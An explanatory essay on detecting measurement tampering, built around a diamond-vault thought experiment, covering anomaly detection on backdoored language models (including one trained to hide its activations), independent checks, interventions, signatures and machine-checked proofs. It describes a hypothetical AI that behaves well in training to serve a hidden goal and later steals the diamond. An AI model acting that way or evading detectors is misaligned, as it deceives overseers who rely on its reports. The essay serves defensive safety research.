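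The researchers tried this on language models with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. In one model, the trigger was a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer. The new method had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.454 to 0.761 for four detectors based on activations. Another model had been trained to make its activations look normal when the trigger was present. On that model, the new method scored 1.000 and the other detectors scored 0.365 to 0.910.

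These results are consistent with the proof that someone can plant an undetectable backdoor. That proof concerns examining a classifier without an input that triggers the backdoor, whereas these detectors are given one. ARC expected detection to be far easier with such an input.

A version of the new method that compares all the test inputs with one another also perfectly separated Alice from Bob on addition. But the trusted and test questions were equally difficult, whereas in the vault people can vouch only for simple plans, so a detector has to generalize from easy cases to hard ones. The method is also slow. It takes 12 to 26 seconds per input on the language models, while the activation-based detectors take about a tenth of a second.

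### When a new reason is harmless

A model can predict a diamond for a new reason even if nobody has tampered with anything. Suppose no trusted case involved a drone. In a new case, a thief's drone lifts the diamond, but a guard knocks the drone down and the diamond falls back into place. The diamond is safe, but the explanation for the prediction differs from the one in every trusted case, so the detector may raise an alarm.

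How often this happens depends on how broadly developers define the normal reason. With a narrow definition, an unfamiliar type of drill might set off the alarm. A definition as broad as "someone acted to keep a diamond on camera" counts both guarding the diamond and faking the image as normal. Trusted examples alone do not determine how broad the definition should be.

The same difficulty arises if an AI system behaves well during training only to serve some other goal. If it later steals the diamond for that goal, its underlying reason has not changed. ARC hopes to detect the theft anyway. During training, the system always decides to answer honestly, so its answers vary only because its beliefs about the world vary. During the theft, its answers also vary because of its strategy, which is a different mechanism. Whether a detector could detect this difference depends on the missing definition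 of an explanation.

One idea for separating harmless novelty from tampering is to delete parts of a plan and see what the model predicts. If half of an honest plan is deleted, the thief may succeed, but all the cameras will still show an empty vault. Deleting half of a tampering plan may leave one camera showing a diamond while another shows an empty vault. A program could search for deletions that produce such contradictions, though a plan with 40 steps has about a trillion subsets.

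This test can also wrongly flag an honest guard. If a thief tries to hack both cameras and the guard's plan protects them, deleting half of that plan may leave one camera hacked and the other working. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that their approach has the same problem when someone other than the AI tries to tamper. The test can miss real tampering too. If the plan is to hire an expert who fakes every camera, deleting that step leaves every camera working, so the cameras don't contradict each other.

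Finally, the trusted examples must be free of tampering. When 5% of the trusted images contained the backdoor's trigger, the AUROC of one version of the method in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* fell from 0.997 to 0.878, and that of another from 0.984 to 0.931. These losses are modest, but someone still has to know that the other 95% are clean, which requires evidence from outside the same measurements.

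### Independent measurements

The simplest source of such evidence is another measurement that the fake does not pass. Suppose 20% of apparently safe vaults are fakes, and that all the real diamonds but only a tenth of the fakes pass a new check. Among the vaults that pass, the share of fakes falls to 2.4%. A second, equally good check reduces it to 0.25% if the two checks' errors are independent. If the same fakes pass both checks, the share stays at 2.4%.

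Adding a scale to a camera is therefore usually better than adding a second camera. A photograph can fool any number of cameras, but it weighs almost nothing, so a scale can detect it. A thief who knows about the scale can still leave a stone of the right weight. The checks can also stop being independent if developers reward a system for passing the new one, because training then reinforces fakes that pass both. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping one check out of training and using it only for occasional audits.

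Comparing a measurement with related quantities can also show whether the measurement is wrong or the world has changed. If a thermometer in a cold room suddenly reads 40°C and the ice beside it stays frozen, the thermometer is probably faulty. If the ice melts, the room has probably warmed up. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) formalises the two cases as different changes to a causal graph, a diagram of which quantities affect which others. This reasoning depends on knowing how the quantities normally affect one another, and it fails if someone has tampered with both the thermometer and the ice.

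### Intervening instead of watching

An inspector can also change something and see whether the measurements respond as they should. If the cameras might be showing a recording, the inspector can switch the vault's light on or off at random, once a minute for 20 minutes. There are 2^20 possible sequences, so a recording made beforehand has about a one in a million chance of matching the whole sequence. If the images match, the inspector can rule out an old recording.

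Images that pass the light test may still show a glass replica, which gets light and dark just as a diamond does. Ruling out a replica takes a different intervention, such as testing the stone's hardness. A program could also pass the light test by detecting the real light level and drawing a diamond to match. An intervention separates real from fake only if the two respond differently and the adversary cannot predict or imitate the right response.

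Interventions can be expensive or destructive. For example, someone has to cut open a papaya to taste it. Developers can test a random sample this way to estimate how common fakes are. This works poorly if fakes are very rare, because the sample will probably contain none.

Roger and colleagues suggest that developers can also intervene inside a model when they already know how the truth, the tampering and the measurements are related. Changing the part of the model that seems to represent the diamond should then change all the predicted measurements, while changing the part that represents a hacked camera should change only the prediction for that camera.

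### Records of origin

A record of origin is evidence about where an item came from, whatever it looks like. A camera could digitally sign each image with a secret key stored in the camera. Anyone could then check that the image came from a device with that key and that nobody had altered it since. This check would detect images edited on the way to the guard, even if no classifier could tell them from real ones.

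The camera's signature does not prove that the diamond was in front of the lens. If a thief holds up a photograph of the diamond, the camera signs an image of the photograph. Anyone who steals the key can sign fake images. A thief could also reuse an old image, because its signature remains valid, so the signed data should include the time or a random number supplied by the guard. Watermarks in machine-written text are also evidence of origin, but rewording can remove them.

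For physical objects, the record also has to stay matched with the right item. A certificate may correctly describe a diamond that someone has since replaced. A sealed container or an unbroken list of everyone who handled the stone can help, if those people are honest and the first entry was correct. A missing record proves little on its own, because many real items never had one.

### Machine-checked proofs

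Some properties are defined exactly enough to be proved. The program that doubles its first number passes two tests of addition, but nobody can prove that it returns x + y for all x and y, because it fails for 1 + 2. A proof can cover every case at once, while testing every case is rarely practical. Two 32-bit numbers can form about 18 quintillion pairs, which would take almost 600 years to test at a billion per second.

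A major obstacle to formal verification has been the amount of expert work it needs. The proof that the core of the operating system seL4 works correctly took 20 person-years. A language model can do some of this work, and nobody has to trust the model, because a separate program checks every step of its proof. This checker rejects any proof with an invalid step, whereas a language model used as a grader can be fooled by a fluent but wrong solution. A false proof could pass only if there were a flaw in the checker or in the assumptions it accepts.

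A proof establishes only the exact statement it proves. Suppose a proof shows that single-threaded programs built from a software library cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs, multithreaded programs, or other kinds of error. A useless program that always returns zero could also satisfy this property.

Someone therefore has to check that the formal statement captures what people want, and that the mathematical description of the software matches what runs on the chip. For the simulated vault, the statement is easy to write, because the diamond is safe exactly when the program's list contains a diamond object. For a real vault, a proof could show that the alarm software always responds correctly to its sensors, but someone would still have to check by measurement whether the sensors are detecting a real diamond.
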